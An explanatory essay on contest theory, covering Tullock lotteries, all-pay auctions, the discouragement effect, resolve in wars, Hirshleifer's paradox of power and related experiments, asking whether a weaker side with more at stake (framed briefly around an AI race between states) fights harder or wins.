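# When the Weaker Side Has More at Stake: Contests, Wars and the AI Race

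## What does it mean for the weaker side to have more at stake?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources they cannot get back to raise their chance of winning a prize. Lawsuits, patent races, election campaigns and wars are all examples. Suppose a city and a small town both want the government to build a new laboratory on their land. The city has practised lobbyists, so each dollar it spends influences the ministry as much as two dollars from the town. But the city already has plenty of employers and would gain only $10 million from the laboratory, while the town, whose mill has closed, would gain $30 million. The town is the weaker side because its spending has less effect, but it has three times as much at stake.

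### Ability, effort and stake

Ability is how much a unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning. Baik's *Effort levels in contests with two asymmetric players* represents it as a single number. When both players put in the same effort, the one with more ability wins more than half the time. The weaker side is the one with less ability or fewer resources, regardless of how much it cares about winning.

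Effort means the resources that a side puts in and cannot recover, whether it wins or loses. Models usually measure it in money so that it can be subtracted from the value of the prize. Some, such as the one in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), give each player both a valuation of the prize and a cost per unit of effort. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, divides each player's payoff by its valuation and finds that only the ratio of cost to valuation affects what the player does. Doubling a side's valuation therefore has the same effect on its effort as halving what each hour or soldier costs it. To infer a high stake from hard fighting, one must rule out a low cost of effort.

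The stake is what a side gains by winning rather than losing. Call the value of victory W and the value of defeat L. A side that does not mind risk for its own sake then expects

chance of winning × W + chance of losing × L − effort,

which is the same as

L + chance of winning × (W − L) − effort.

The L at the front stays the same whatever the side spends, so only the gap, W − L, enters the decision. Making defeat worse therefore raises the stake exactly as much as making victory better by the same amount. If the laboratory were already in the town and the ministry were thinking of moving it to the city, the town would gain nothing by winning but lose $30 million by losing. Its stake would still be $30 million, so it would lobby just as hard. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of winning a battle in this way, as the difference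 between what a player can expect after winning it and after losing it.

A penalty for losing is exactly equivalent to a prize for winning only when a single round of spending settles the contest. If the contest can drag on, a side may prefer to put off a defeat it cannot avoid, because a loss next year weighs less than a loss today. *Continuing Wars of Attrition* (McAfee, 2000) models this by giving winning a positive value, losing a negative one, and an endless stalemate a value of zero.

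### From effort to chances

The rule that turns both sides' efforts into chances of winning is the contest success function. The best-known version treats effort like lottery tickets. If the town spends x and the city spends y, and the city's dollars count double, then

town's chance = x / (x + 2y).

When each spends $3 million, the city holds six of the nine tickets and has a two-in-three chance of winning. The town has to spend $6 million against the city's $3 million to make the odds even. Economists call this a lottery contest, or a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

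How much it helps to outspend a rival depends on how much luck the function leaves in. A common variant raises each side's effort to some power before working out the shares. If one of two equally able rivals spends twice as much as the other, it wins 67% of the time with a power of 1, which is the plain lottery, and 59% of the time with a power of one half. With a power of zero, effort makes no difference. The all-pay auction is the opposite extreme. *Dynamic Contests* (Konrad, 2010) describes it as a contest without noise, in which the highest effort wins for certain and everybody pays. A side that knows it will be outspent still has some reason to spend in a lottery, but none in an all-pay auction.

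### Spending more, winning more, ending up better off

People who expect the side with more at stake to do well in a contest often conflate three claims: that it will spend more than its rival, that it will win more often than not, and that it will end up better off. Laboratory experiments show that some of these claims can easily be true when others are false.

If the lobbying is a lottery contest and each side spends the amount that serves it best given what the other spends (a Nash equilibrium), the town spends $7.2 million and the city $2.4 million. The town is the favourite, with a 60% chance of winning. After its costs, it can expect to gain $10.8 million, less than the $15 million it could have expected if the ministry had tossed a coin and neither side had lobbied.

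If the laboratory is worth $15 million to the town instead of $30 million, the town still values it more than the city does and still outspends the city, by about $3.7 million to $2.4 million, but its chance of winning drops to 43%. Baik's general result is that a weaker player who values the prize more tries harder, but becomes the favourite only if its extra valuation is large enough to overcome its shortfall in ability.

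The source of the town's stake also affects whether it ends up better off, though not how it behaves. Suppose again that the laboratory already stands in the town and losing it would cost $30 million. Spending and odds are the same as before, with the town a 60% favourite, but it can now expect to finish $19.2 million poorer than if nobody had challenged it. A high stake of this sort makes the town fight harder, but it is a vulnerability. Corchón works out a related threshold for two rivals of equal ability. The rival who values the prize more does better from the contest than from a free coin toss for the prize only if it values the prize at least about 2.4 times as much as the other does.

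"Tries harder" can also refer either to the amount a side spends or to the share of its resources that it gives up, which is some indication of how much it is prepared to sacrifice. McAfee's example is the early American telephone industry, where AT&T fought a series of contests with small regional companies. AT&T could afford to outspend any one of them, but it had other uses for its money, while a regional company might devote everything it had to survival. Suppose a large firm spends $10 million of its $1 billion and a small firm spends $5 million of its $10 million. The small firm has given up half its resources and the large firm 1%, but in a lottery contest between equally able firms the odds depend on the amounts spent, so the large firm still wins two times in three.

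### One-shot spending, endurance and races

Laboratory contests involve one-shot spending, in which both sides commit their effort once and the success function determines the winner. Lottery contests and all-pay auctions are examples. In these contests, a side with a higher stake spends more.

In a contest of endurance, or war of attrition, both sides use up resources until one quits and loses. A side with more at stake may find it worth holding out longer. McAfee treats the browser war of the 1990s as a war of attrition. Netscape was fighting for its existence, and a loss would have reduced it to a website. Microsoft had far more money, but it also had other profitable uses for that money and could return to its other businesses if it lost.

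A race with a finish line is a series of battles in which the first side to win a set number takes the prize. Konrad's example is the men's final at Wimbledon, which goes to the first player to win three sets. In a tug-of-war, a related contest, a side must get a certain number of wins ahead, so it can in principle go on for ever. A race is distinctive because the value of winning the next battle depends on how far each side still has to go, and so can differ greatly from the value of the final prize.

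Real conflicts can combine these types. In a war, battles shift the front, as in a race or a tug-of-war, but the fighting also continually drains both sides' resources, which may make one side quit long before the battles decide the outcome.

### The discouragement effect

The main reason to expect a weaker side to try less is the discouragement effect. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) describe the usual explanation in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* before criticizing it. The weaker player is less likely to win, so it gains less from each extra unit of effort and cuts back. The stronger player sees that it faces less resistance and cuts back too, so total effort falls.

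This does happen in a lottery contest, but the effect is small. If the city and the town both valued the laboratory at $10 million and their dollars counted equally, each would spend $2.5 million. If the city's dollars counted double, each would spend about $2.2 million. Both sides cut their spending by the same amount, so the town's chance of winning falls to one in three only because its dollars count half as much as the city's.

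Races produce a much stronger version of this effect. Konrad considers two players who value the final prize equally, at 1, and who fight each battle as a lottery contest. The leader needs one more win and the laggard needs two. If the laggard wins the next battle, the players are level with one to play, and that position is worth 1/4 to each of them (half a chance of the prize, less the 1/4 each would spend on effort). So the laggard is fighting for 1/4, while the leader is fighting for the difference between the whole prize and a level position, which is 3/4. The laggard's stake in the next battle is a third of the leader's because it is behind, even though both want the final prize equally. With equal effort in every battle, the laggard would come back to win one time in four. When the players choose their efforts according to these stakes, it wins one time in eight. If each battle is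 an all-pay auction instead, the laggard stops fighting altogether, because in a level final battle the players would on average spend as much as the whole prize is worth, so it gains nothing by catching up.

Drugov and Ryvkin deny that the effect has any robust basis in one-shot contests. In one of their counterexamples, the chance of winning depends on luck and the difference between the two sides' outputs. As the players become more unequal, the stronger one raises its effort by more than the weaker one reduces it, so total effort rises. They treat the lottery contest with unequal ability, where both players reduce their effort, as a special case. If the players differ in their stakes instead, total effort can rise or fall, depending on whether one stake rises alone or the other also falls correspondingly.

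Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, studied 4,776 professional darts matches from 2010 to 2020. Darts is a useful test because players do not interfere with each other's throws and the draw assigns weaker players opponents of varying strength more or less at random. The wider the gap in ability, the worse the weaker player performed, even when the gap was moderate. The stronger player did not relax, however, and if anything played slightly better. Brox and Goller suggest that top players may choke in close matches, or may dread the regret of losing to someone much weaker. Favourites therefore won even more often than their skill alone would predict. The study is good evidence that weaker players perform worse when outmatched, but it measures performance rather than spending and varies the gap in ability rather than the gap in stakes, so it is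 poor evidence on what happens when they have more to lose.

*From Custer to Thermopylae* (Gelder, 2014) adds a penalty for losing and some impatience to the model of a race. The laggard, which gave up in earlier models, now makes a last stand to avoid the penalty, and the leader defends its lead if the laggard threatens it.

### Resolve

Scholars of war and crisis often use the word "resolve" for a side's willingness to keep bearing losses or risks. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) defines a state's resolve in a nuclear crisis as the greatest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it will run to prevail. Resolve in this sense rises with the value of prevailing and with what the state would lose by giving in, which are the two components of the stake. It falls as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

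Two sides with equal stakes may differ in resolve because they may feel their losses differently. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer argues that resolve comes from stakes interacting with traits such as patience, self-control and attitudes to risk and honour. He contrasts France, which fought on after nearly a third of a million of its soldiers were killed, missing or wounded at Verdun, with the United States, which halted its operations in Somalia after 18 of its soldiers died in Mogadishu. This comparison cannot separate the effect of stakes from that of traits, since France was fighting an invader on its own soil and the United States was not.

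Resolve also cannot be observed directly, and another side's breaking point is hard to work out, according to NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a talk by Kertzer. That invites circular reasoning, in which we say a side held out because it was resolved and then cite the fact that it held out as evidence of its resolve. An observer can at least try to estimate stakes before the fighting ends.

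The balance of resolve compares two sides' resolve separately from their power, but some accounts make resolve depend partly on power. A model published by NDU Press (2016) treats resolve as a combination of stakes, risk tolerance and credible capabilities, so it includes part of power in resolve. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that a larger arsenal helps a state win nuclear crises by shifting the balance of resolve in its favor. If that is right, having more at stake does not guarantee that the weaker side will be more resolute.

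Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that great powers can lose to much weaker opponents because the great power's survival is not at stake and the war competes with its other goals, while invasion makes the weaker side willing to make very great sacrifices. The question for the AI race is whether a state that trails its rival has more at stake and, if so, whether that would lead it to race harder, hold out longer or win.

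## How much more must the weaker side care before it matches the stronger one?

To have an even chance in a lottery contest, the weaker side must value winning more than its rival does, by the same factor as its rival's advantage in ability. If each dollar the stronger side spends is as effective as three of the weaker side's, the weaker side must value winning three times as much. It will outspend its rival, though, if it values winning even slightly more.

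### Deriving the rule

Call the stronger side's stake v1 and its spending x1, and the weaker side's v2 and x2. Let s be the ratio of their abilities, which was 2 for the city and the town. The weaker side's chance of winning is then

p = x2 / (s·x1 + x2).

Suppose the weaker side raises its spending by 1%. Its chance of winning goes up by about 1% of p × (1 − p), which is worth 1% of v2 × p × (1 − p) to it, and the increase costs it 1% of x2. It goes on adding money until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, so it stops where

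x2 = v2 × p × (1 − p).

The stronger side does the same sum. Its own chance is 1 − p and its rival's is p, so the product is the same, and it stops where

x1 = v1 × p × (1 − p).

Each side spends the same fraction of its stake, so x2/x1 equals v2/v1. Ability affects how large that fraction is, but two sides that care equally spend equally, however unequal their abilities. Putting the two amounts back into the formula for p gives

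p = v2 / (s·v1 + v2),

which is more than one half only if v2/v1 is more than s.

This is the lottery version of Baik's 1994 result about when a weaker player becomes the favourite. The equal-fraction rule comes from *Two-Player Asymmetric Contests with Ratio-Form Contest Success Functions* (Baik 2004), which covers a wider family of contests where the odds depend only on the ratio of the two efforts. In these contests, the fraction of its stake that each side spends never exceeds the smaller of the two sides' chances of winning, so it is never more than half.

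### A worked example

Suppose s is 3 and the stronger side's stake is 100. The expected gains below are what each side wins on average, minus what it spends on effort.

| Weaker side's stake | Stronger side spends | Weaker side spends | Weaker side's chance | Stronger side's expected gain | Weaker side's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 25% | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| 200 | 24 | 48 | 40% | 36 | 32 |
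| 300 | 25 | 75 | 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 600 | 22.2 | 133.3 | 67% | 11.1 | 266.7 |

With equal stakes, the weaker side wins one time in four, because each of its dollars buys one lottery ticket and each of its rival's buys three. If it values the prize at 200 and its rival values it at 100, it spends twice as much as its rival but holds only 48 tickets against 72. The two sides draw level, with 75 tickets each, when the weaker side values the prize at 300, three times as much as its rival. Beyond that, each further increase in its stake improves its chances by less. To win nine times in ten, it would have to value the prize at 2,700, or 27 times as much as its rival. This assumes that the weaker side can find the money, which it often can't.

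The stronger side's stake never changes, yet its spending climbs from 18.75 when the weaker side's stake is 100 to 25 when that stake is 300, then falls as the stake rises further. This happens because its spending depends on p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. An extra dollar moves the odds most in a close contest. The stronger side's increase in spending cancels some of the benefit the weaker side gets from its higher stake. If the stronger side had kept spending 18.75 when its rival's stake rose to 300, the weaker side would have spent about 74 and won 57% of the time instead of 50%.

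Once the weaker side is the favourite, its abler rival cuts back, because the discouragement effect falls on the underdog regardless of ability. Baik proves this pattern for a general class of contests. A player who comes to value the prize more always spends more, while the rival spends more until the contest is even and less after that. Total spending rises until the contest is even, and can then rise or fall (in the example it keeps rising, from 100 to about 156). Baik also lets the players choose when to commit their effort. This doesn't change which player is the favourite, but both spend less in a lopsided contest.

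An organiser who wants as much effort as possible may therefore try to make the contest more even. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013), a review of contests between unequal players, describes a proposal by the economist Nti to count only part of the effort made by the player who values the prize more, so that this player tries harder.

### Why three times may not be enough

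The threshold of s assumes a plain lottery. If luck matters more, as in the variant with a power of one half, each side still spends in proportion to its stake. When s is 3, a weaker side that cares three times as much as its rival spends three times as much, but gets only 1.7 times the tickets it would have had with equal spending, so its chance of winning is 37%. To make the contest even, it needs nine times its rival's stake, or s squared.

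The same thing happens if each further unit of effort is harder to produce than the last, as it is for a runner near exhaustion or an army that has already called up its best recruits. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) has a formula of this kind, in which the odds rise with the square root of the ratio of the stakes.

A greater stake also helps the weaker side less if ability takes a different form. In Baik's model, a stronger player's effort counts for a fixed multiple of a weaker player's. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues instead raise each player's effort to a power and give the stronger player the higher power, so that extra effort is also more effective for the stronger player. They define "balanced rent-seeking" as a contest in which one player's strength exactly offsets the other's motivation, so that both spend the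 same amount. The stronger player still wins more often, at least when each spends more than one unit. Suppose the weaker player has a power of one half and a stake of 200, and the stronger player has a power of 1 and a stake of 100. Each spends 16, and the weaker player wins only one time in five. In Baik's model, a player with twice the stake would have spent twice as much as its rival.

A high stake may also have no effect on effort if the loser can buy the prize from the winner afterwards. Suppose the weaker side values the prize at 200, the stronger side values it at 100, and they would agree on a price of 150. Winning then saves the weaker side 150 or earns the stronger side 150, so each spends about 28 on the fight, and the weaker side's chance of winning is 25% instead of the 40% it would have without a sale. Both sides are still better off with the sale. The weaker side's expected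 gain rises from 32 to 59, because it ends up with the prize either way, and the stronger side's rises from 36 to 84. Whether the weaker side's higher stake makes it fight harder therefore depends partly on whether the two sides can make a deal and keep it.

### When the best performance wins for certain

Luck plays no part in an all-pay auction, so a small edge can be decisive. Suppose the stronger side needs 1 unit of effort for each unit of performance and the weaker side needs 3, the same threefold advantage as before.

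*All-Pay Contests* (Siegel 2008) defines a player's reach as the highest score it can choose without ending up worse off, assuming that score is sure to win. If each unit of score costs the same, reach is the stake divided by the unit cost, because at that score the total cost equals the stake. The stronger side, with a stake of 100 and a unit cost of 1, has a reach of 100. A weaker side with a stake of 200 and a unit cost of 3 has a reach of 66.7.

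Both sides have to vary their performance unpredictably. If the stronger side always delivered 50, the weaker side would either deliver slightly more or give up, in which case the stronger side would be wasting its money. The standard solution goes back to Hillman and Riley, who applied it to lobbying in 1989, and to Baye, Kovenock and de Vries in 1996. The side with the longer reach picks a performance at random between zero and its rival's reach. The side with the shorter reach sometimes stays out and otherwise picks at random from the same range. The bigger the gap in reach, the more often it stays out.

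The weaker side stays out a third of the time when its stake is 200. It has an even chance of winning when it competes, so it wins one time in three overall. The table repeats the earlier stakes and gives average spending, since the amounts now vary between contests.

| Weaker side's stake | Weaker side's reach | Stronger side spends | Weaker side spends | Weaker side's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
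| 100 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 17% |
| 200 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33% |
| 300 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 50% |
| 600 | 200 | 25 | 150 | 75% |

In the all-pay auction, as in the lottery, average spending is proportional to stakes, and the two sides have equal chances when the weaker side cares three times as much as the stronger one. The stronger side's spending also peaks at that point. But the weaker side's chance of winning is lower than in the lottery if its stake is below this threshold, and higher if its stake is above it. With equal stakes, its chance is 17%, compared with 25% in the lottery, while with six times the stronger side's stake it is 75%, compared with 67%.

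The sides differ even more in what they gain. When the weaker side's stake is 200, it would lose money by performing above 66.7. Its rival could always perform slightly above that level and gain about 33.3. Siegel proves that the stronger side's expected gain is exactly 33.3 and the weaker side's is zero. A weaker side that cares twice as much as its rival therefore spends 66.7 on average and wins a third of the time, but only breaks even. Its expected gain is zero at every stake up to 300. At a stake of 600, it can expect to gain 300 and its rival nothing.

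Siegel also allows for head starts. Suppose the stronger side has a performance of 80 before it makes any effort. For a weaker side with a stake of 200, reaching 80 would take more effort than the prize is worth, so it gives up and its rival wins without further effort. The weaker side needs a stake above 240 to have any reason to compete, and 540 to match its rival's reach. An observer who saw it make no effort might conclude that it didn't care, though it could value the prize twice as much as its rival does.

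Effort may also change the value of the prize. For example, if two lobbyists give money to a candidate who can only do favours if she is elected, each donation makes her favour more valuable to the other lobbyist too. Betto and Thomas (2024), in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, analyse such contests, with applications that include wars and research races. Without these spillovers, only the player with the lower ratio of cost to value, and therefore the longer reach, profits. With spillovers, a player with higher costs and a lower valuation sometimes does better than its rival, and lowering the underdog's costs can leave it worse off.

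### Spending more and delivering less

The point at which the weaker side starts to try harder than its rival depends on whether effort means the money spent or its effect. In the lottery example with a stake of 200, the weaker side spends $48, twice its rival's $24. But the rival's $24 is as effective as $72 spent by the weaker side, so the weaker side's spending has two-thirds the effect of its rival's.

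The weaker side outspends the stronger one once its stake, v2, passes v1, which is 100. Its performance overtakes its rival's only when its stake passes 300, because the ratio of their performances is x2/(s·x1), which equals v2/(s·v1). The weaker side also becomes the favourite at 300, because performance determines the odds. The all-pay auction gives the same pattern. At a stake of 200, the weaker side spends 66.7 to its rival's 33.3, but its average performance is 22.2 to its rival's 33.3.

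For any stake between 100 and 300, a researcher who counts budgets and one who counts finished products will disagree about which side is trying harder, even though both have measured correctly. Field studies are especially prone to this because output is usually easier to observe than what each side gives up.

### Experiments with unequal ability

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter sets the prize and sees every bid. But most experiments with unequal players give them different abilities and the same prize.

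For *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, March and Sahm (2016) ran lottery contests with 192 students in Munich. In each round, a student had 600 points and could spend any number of them on lottery tickets for a prize. In some sessions, everybody got one ticket per point. In others, one member of each pair got two. The prize was 200 points for the first 20 rounds and 1,000 points for the last 10.

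For the larger prize, the theory predicts that each player will spend 250 points in the equal contest and 222 in the unequal one. After some practice, students in equal contests spent 260 on average. In unequal contests, the stronger players spent almost the same amount, 259, but the weaker players spent only 191. At those averages, the weaker player would win about 27% of the time instead of the predicted 33%. For the smaller prize, the weaker players spent about 10% less than players in equal contests, and the difference was statistically significant only after adjusting for personal characteristics.

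The larger prize raised both players' stakes equally, but the weaker players' average spending rose by a factor of 3.5, compared with 4.4 for the stronger players. A larger prize for both sides may therefore widen the gap in their spending, even though the ratio of their stakes stays the same.

The weaker players' spending on the larger prize also rose over time, from 155 in the first three rounds to 230 in the last three. March and Sahm put the more cautious half of the students in the weaker role first, then gave that role to the bolder half midway through. The rise may therefore reflect the change of players as much as players learning not to be discouraged.

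March and Sahm suggest that the stronger players keep up their effort because they expect to win and would be disappointed to lose. In their model, disappointment has the same effect on effort as a larger stake. The favourites would then have been spending as if the prize were worth about 35% more to them than to their rivals. If that gap persisted when the stakes changed, a player with half its rival's ability would need 2.7 times its rival's stake, rather than twice, to have an even chance. Brox and Goller's simpler explanation for the darts players is that the better player may not foresee that the other will slacken.

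An earlier experiment found that inequality discouraged both sides. *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests* (Fonseca, 2009) had students bid for a prize of 200 points by adding coloured balls to a virtual bag. In the unequal version, each point bought the stronger player seven balls and the weaker player three. In the last ten of 30 rounds, players in equal contests bid 85 on average, while in unequal contests the weaker players bid 61 and the stronger ones 62. The theory implies that both sides will bid the same amount for equal prizes, but both bid well above the 42 it predicts for the unequal contests. March and Sahm point out that Fonseca's prize was worth only about 20 pence.

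Fonseca's weaker players were split, which the averages don't show. Nearly a third of their bids were 20 points or less, and about a quarter were above 100. The split was even clearer when the stronger player had to bid first. In theory, the stronger player should then bid 86 and the weaker one should give up. About two times in five, the stronger player bid between 60 and 100 and the weaker one bid little or nothing. But a substantial number of weaker players responded with very large bids, which lost them money on average.

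Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality and competitive effort*, likewise found that disadvantaged players tended either to give up or to match their opponents. The study compared inequality in ability, resources and possible outcomes, and total effort was highest when abilities were unequal. Disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively to unequal ability, but not to the other kinds of inequality. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that a desire to win drives behaviour when the rules favour one side. In their survey, *Experimental Research on Contests*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) nevertheless conclude that discouragement affects weaker players more than stronger ones. Both findings can be true if some weaker players fight and others quit, since the average depends on how many do each.

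The desire to win also affects the threshold. Chowdhury and colleagues report that people in lottery contests regularly spend more than the theory predicts, and one explanation they list is that people enjoy winning for its own sake. March and Sahm's figures are consistent with this explanation. In their equal contests, people spent, on average, what the theory predicts for a prize worth about 41 points more than the real one, whether the real one was 200 or 1,000 points.

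If both sides enjoy winning equally, this adds the same amount to each stake and brings the ratio of stakes closer to one. In the earlier example, s is 3 and the stakes are 100 and 300. If winning itself is worth 100 to each side, the effective stakes are 200 and 400, and the weaker side's chance of winning drops from 50% to 40%. The prize alone would have to be worth 500 to the weaker side to make the contest even. National pride could have the same effect between rival states if both feel it about equally.

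### Experiments with unequal stakes

In *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022) ran all-pay auctions with students in Bonn. The prize was worth 180 to one player and 60 to the other, and a unit of effort cost both the same. They call the player who valued the prize more the stronger one, but the two had equal ability.

In theory, the player with three times the stake should bid three times as much, 30 on average against 10. After some practice, players bid 33.3 and 12.4 on average, a ratio of 2.7. The player with more at stake gained 107 points a round, close to the predicted 120, while the other roughly broke even, as predicted.

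Fonseca describes an earlier experiment by Davis and Reilly (1998), in which the prize was worth different amounts to different players. In both lottery contests and all-pay auctions, players bid more than the theory implied, but the excess was smaller when one player valued the prize more than the rest did.

These results support the rule that spending follows stakes. But none of the experiments gave the less able player the larger stake, so they don't test whether the weaker side becomes the favourite when the ratio of stakes passes the ratio of abilities. That claim rests on the theory, and the behaviour of March and Sahm's favourites suggests that the true threshold may be higher.

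Llorente-Saguer and colleagues also found that the rules of a contest can outweigh a large difference in stakes. In one version, they capped bids at 53 and awarded every tie to the player with the lower stake. That player bid 31 on average, while the player with three times as much at stake bid 27.

### Attackers and defenders

Another group of experiments seems closer to a small country resisting a large one. The psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues developed contests in which one player attacks and the other defends. In the version in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, each player starts with 10 units of money and secretly decides how many to invest in the conflict. If the attacker invests more than the defender, the attacker takes everything the defender held back, leaving the defender with nothing. Otherwise, both keep what they did not invest. People from 51 countries each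 made 27 decisions as an attacker and 27 as a defender, with each unit worth a minute of the average wage in their country.

According to Chowdhury and colleagues, De Dreu and Gross concluded in 2019 that defending comes more spontaneously than attacking and succeeds more often. Both sides have the same amount at stake, so a larger stake doesn't explain the defenders' advantage. If the defender has held back 6 units, a successful attack transfers those 6 units to the attacker. Defenders have more to lose only in the sense that they alone can end up with nothing.

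The rules of these experiments favour the defender, who wins ties. A defender who loses also forfeits any money it held back, so investing in defence costs it something only if it survives. An attacker pays for its investment whether it wins or loses. If players cared only about money and could invest any fraction of a unit, defenders would invest about 3.7 units on average and attackers about 2.6, and only 37% of attacks would succeed. So even if defenders invest more and usually win, that isn't evidence that people fight harder when they have more at stake. The experiments also don't vary ability.

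De Dreu's colleagues have also run the contest between groups. In *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, three attackers faced three defenders, each with 20 experimental euros, and successful attackers shared the spoils. The experimenters exposed some players' money to a risk of destruction. A threat to the defenders' money lowers the stake, because the money is less valuable to capture or protect. A threat to the attackers' own money lowers the cost of effort, because they give up less by spending it on an attack. Zhang, Gross and colleagues (2019), in *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans*, kept the payoffs fixed and gave some of their 480 male participants the hormone oxytocin. It reduced what they contributed to attacks, so effort can evidently change even when material stakes stay the same.

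An experimenter could test whether the fear of losing everything makes people fight harder by comparing ordinary defenders with defenders who are guaranteed a few units whatever happens. The amount that changes hands would be the same for both groups.

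## What if the weaker side has the will but not the means?

In the examples so far, the weaker side could spend whatever its stake justified, but weaker sides are often also poor. A poor side may give up less by fighting, which makes it fight harder, but it also runs out of resources sooner.

### The paradox of power

Poorer contenders in a struggle often gain ground on richer ones, though one might expect the strong to grow stronger and the weak weaker. The economist Jack Hirshleifer observed this in *The Paradox of Power* (1991). His explanation was that the poor put a larger share of their resources into fighting because fighting is the better use of them, which can be true even if they don't want the prize more than the rich do. He thought this helped to explain why political struggles redistribute income from rich to poor.

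In his model, two sides each divide a fixed stock of resources, such as labour, between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and each side's share of the pool depends on how much it fights. Call the resources R1 and R2, and the amounts that go into fighting F1 and F2. In the simplest version, a unit of productive effort yields one unit of goods whoever supplies it, and shares are proportional to fighting. Side 1's income is then

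F1 / (F1 + F2) × (R1 + R2 − F1 − F2).

Suppose the rich side has 120 units and the poor side 80, and each begins by putting half into fighting and half into production. They fight with 60 and 40 and produce a shared pool of 100. If the poor side moves one more unit from production to fighting, its share of the pool rises by about 0.6 percentage points, so it gains about 0.6 units. The pool shrinks by one unit, but the poor side would have received only 40% of that unit, so it loses 0.4. The rich side would gain 0.4 and lose 0.6 from the same move, so it does better to fight less. They stop adjusting when each puts 50 into fighting, at which point they produce 100 between them and take 50 each.

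The poor side has put 62.5% of its resources into fighting and the rich side about 42%, but these are equal amounts, so each side gets half of the goods. The rich side produces 70 of the 100 units and keeps 50. If they had not fought and had kept their own goods, the rich side would have had 120 units and the poor side 80. The poor side has caught up with its rival only because it lost 30 units while the rich side lost 70.

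In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) show that two equally productive sides put equal amounts into fighting, however unequal their resources, as long as neither runs out. They then end up with equal incomes, which Hirshleifer called the strong form of the paradox of power. In the weak form, the poorer side still ends up with less, but the gap in incomes is smaller than the gap in resources.

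The strong form assumes that everything either side produces can be fought over. If each side could keep half of its output safe, each would put 25 into fighting, and they would end up with 85 and 65. The strong form also assumes that the pool is the sum of what the two sides produce. Hirshleifer's full model, which Heley (2022) restates in *The Paradox of Power*, allows each side's production to make the other's more valuable, as trade between nations might. The rich side then gives up less by moving a few more workers from production to fighting, because it already supplies plenty of what it makes. If the pool is the square of the sum of the square roots of the two sides' productive efforts, for example, the rich side puts about 53 into fighting and the poor side 45. The rich side gets 54% of the pool, which is more than half but less than its 60% share of the resources.

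A side can also fight harder because it is worse at producing goods. Suppose each side has 100 units of resources, but one makes two goods from each unit and the other makes one. By Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formula, the productive side puts 44 units into fighting and the unproductive side puts in 62. Together they produce 150 goods, and the unproductive side expects to get 88 of them. Both sides are fighting over the same pool, so the unproductive side fights harder because it gives up fewer goods for each unit it puts into fighting, not because it has more at stake.

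### When the contest is more decisive

Hirshleifer added that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side if conflict is decisive enough. Decisiveness is the exponent on each side's effort in the contest success function. The table returns to the simplest version of the model, with resources of 120 and 80.

| Decisiveness | Poor side fights with | Rich side fights with | Goods to divide | Poor side's income | Rich side's income |
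|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 80 | 88.1 | 31.9 | 8.8 | 23.1 |

Up to a decisiveness of 4, a more decisive contest makes both sides poorer but leaves them equal. At 4, the poor side has put everything it owns into fighting. Beyond that, only the rich side can add more, and it pulls ahead. At a decisiveness of about 6.2, its share of the goods passes the 60% of resources it started with. But the pool is much smaller by then, and the rich side would have been better off in a contest where luck mattered more.

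If each side's production makes the other's more valuable, the paradox stops holding sooner. In the square-root example, the rich side gets 64% of the pool at a decisiveness of 4, so it has gained relative to the poor side, though the poor side still has something left.

The poor side can also run out of resources to fight with in a less decisive contest if it is poor enough. At a decisiveness of 1, this happens when it has less than a third of its rival's resources. Suppose the two sides have 180 and 20. The poor side puts all 20 into fighting and produces nothing, so all its income is taken from its rival. The rich side puts about 43 into fighting, and the poor side's income is about 43 to the rich side's 94. The poor side gets more than double what it could have produced alone, a better result by that measure than the poor side got with 80. But its income is still less than half its rival's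 because it has nothing more to fight with.

### Experiments on rich and poor players

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith tested the model in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998), using 24 experiments with 279 participants. Players divided their resources between joint production and conflict, at two levels of decisiveness. Rich and poor players competed for the same output, so if the poor fought harder, a larger prize could not be the reason.

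Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, cite the study as support for the paradox. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, also call it support, but they describe it as finding that conflict increased when it was more decisive. The model predicts this, as the table shows, but total fighting can increase even while the gap between rich and poor players widens. A better test of the paradox is whether that gap narrowed. Clarke and Sopher describe a later experiment by Lacomba and colleagues (2016), in which an all-pay auction increased inequality between players and a contest in which luck mattered more reduced it. That fits Hirshleifer's claim about decisiveness.

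Clarke and Sopher also ran their own version, in which pairs first decided how much to invest in preparing for a fight and then bargained over what they had produced. In some sessions both players began with five units, and in others one had seven and the other three. Most players invested more in fighting than the theory predicts, but many then compromised even when a fight would have earned them more. Hirshleifer's model leaves out this bargaining because it assumes that fighting always settles the shares.

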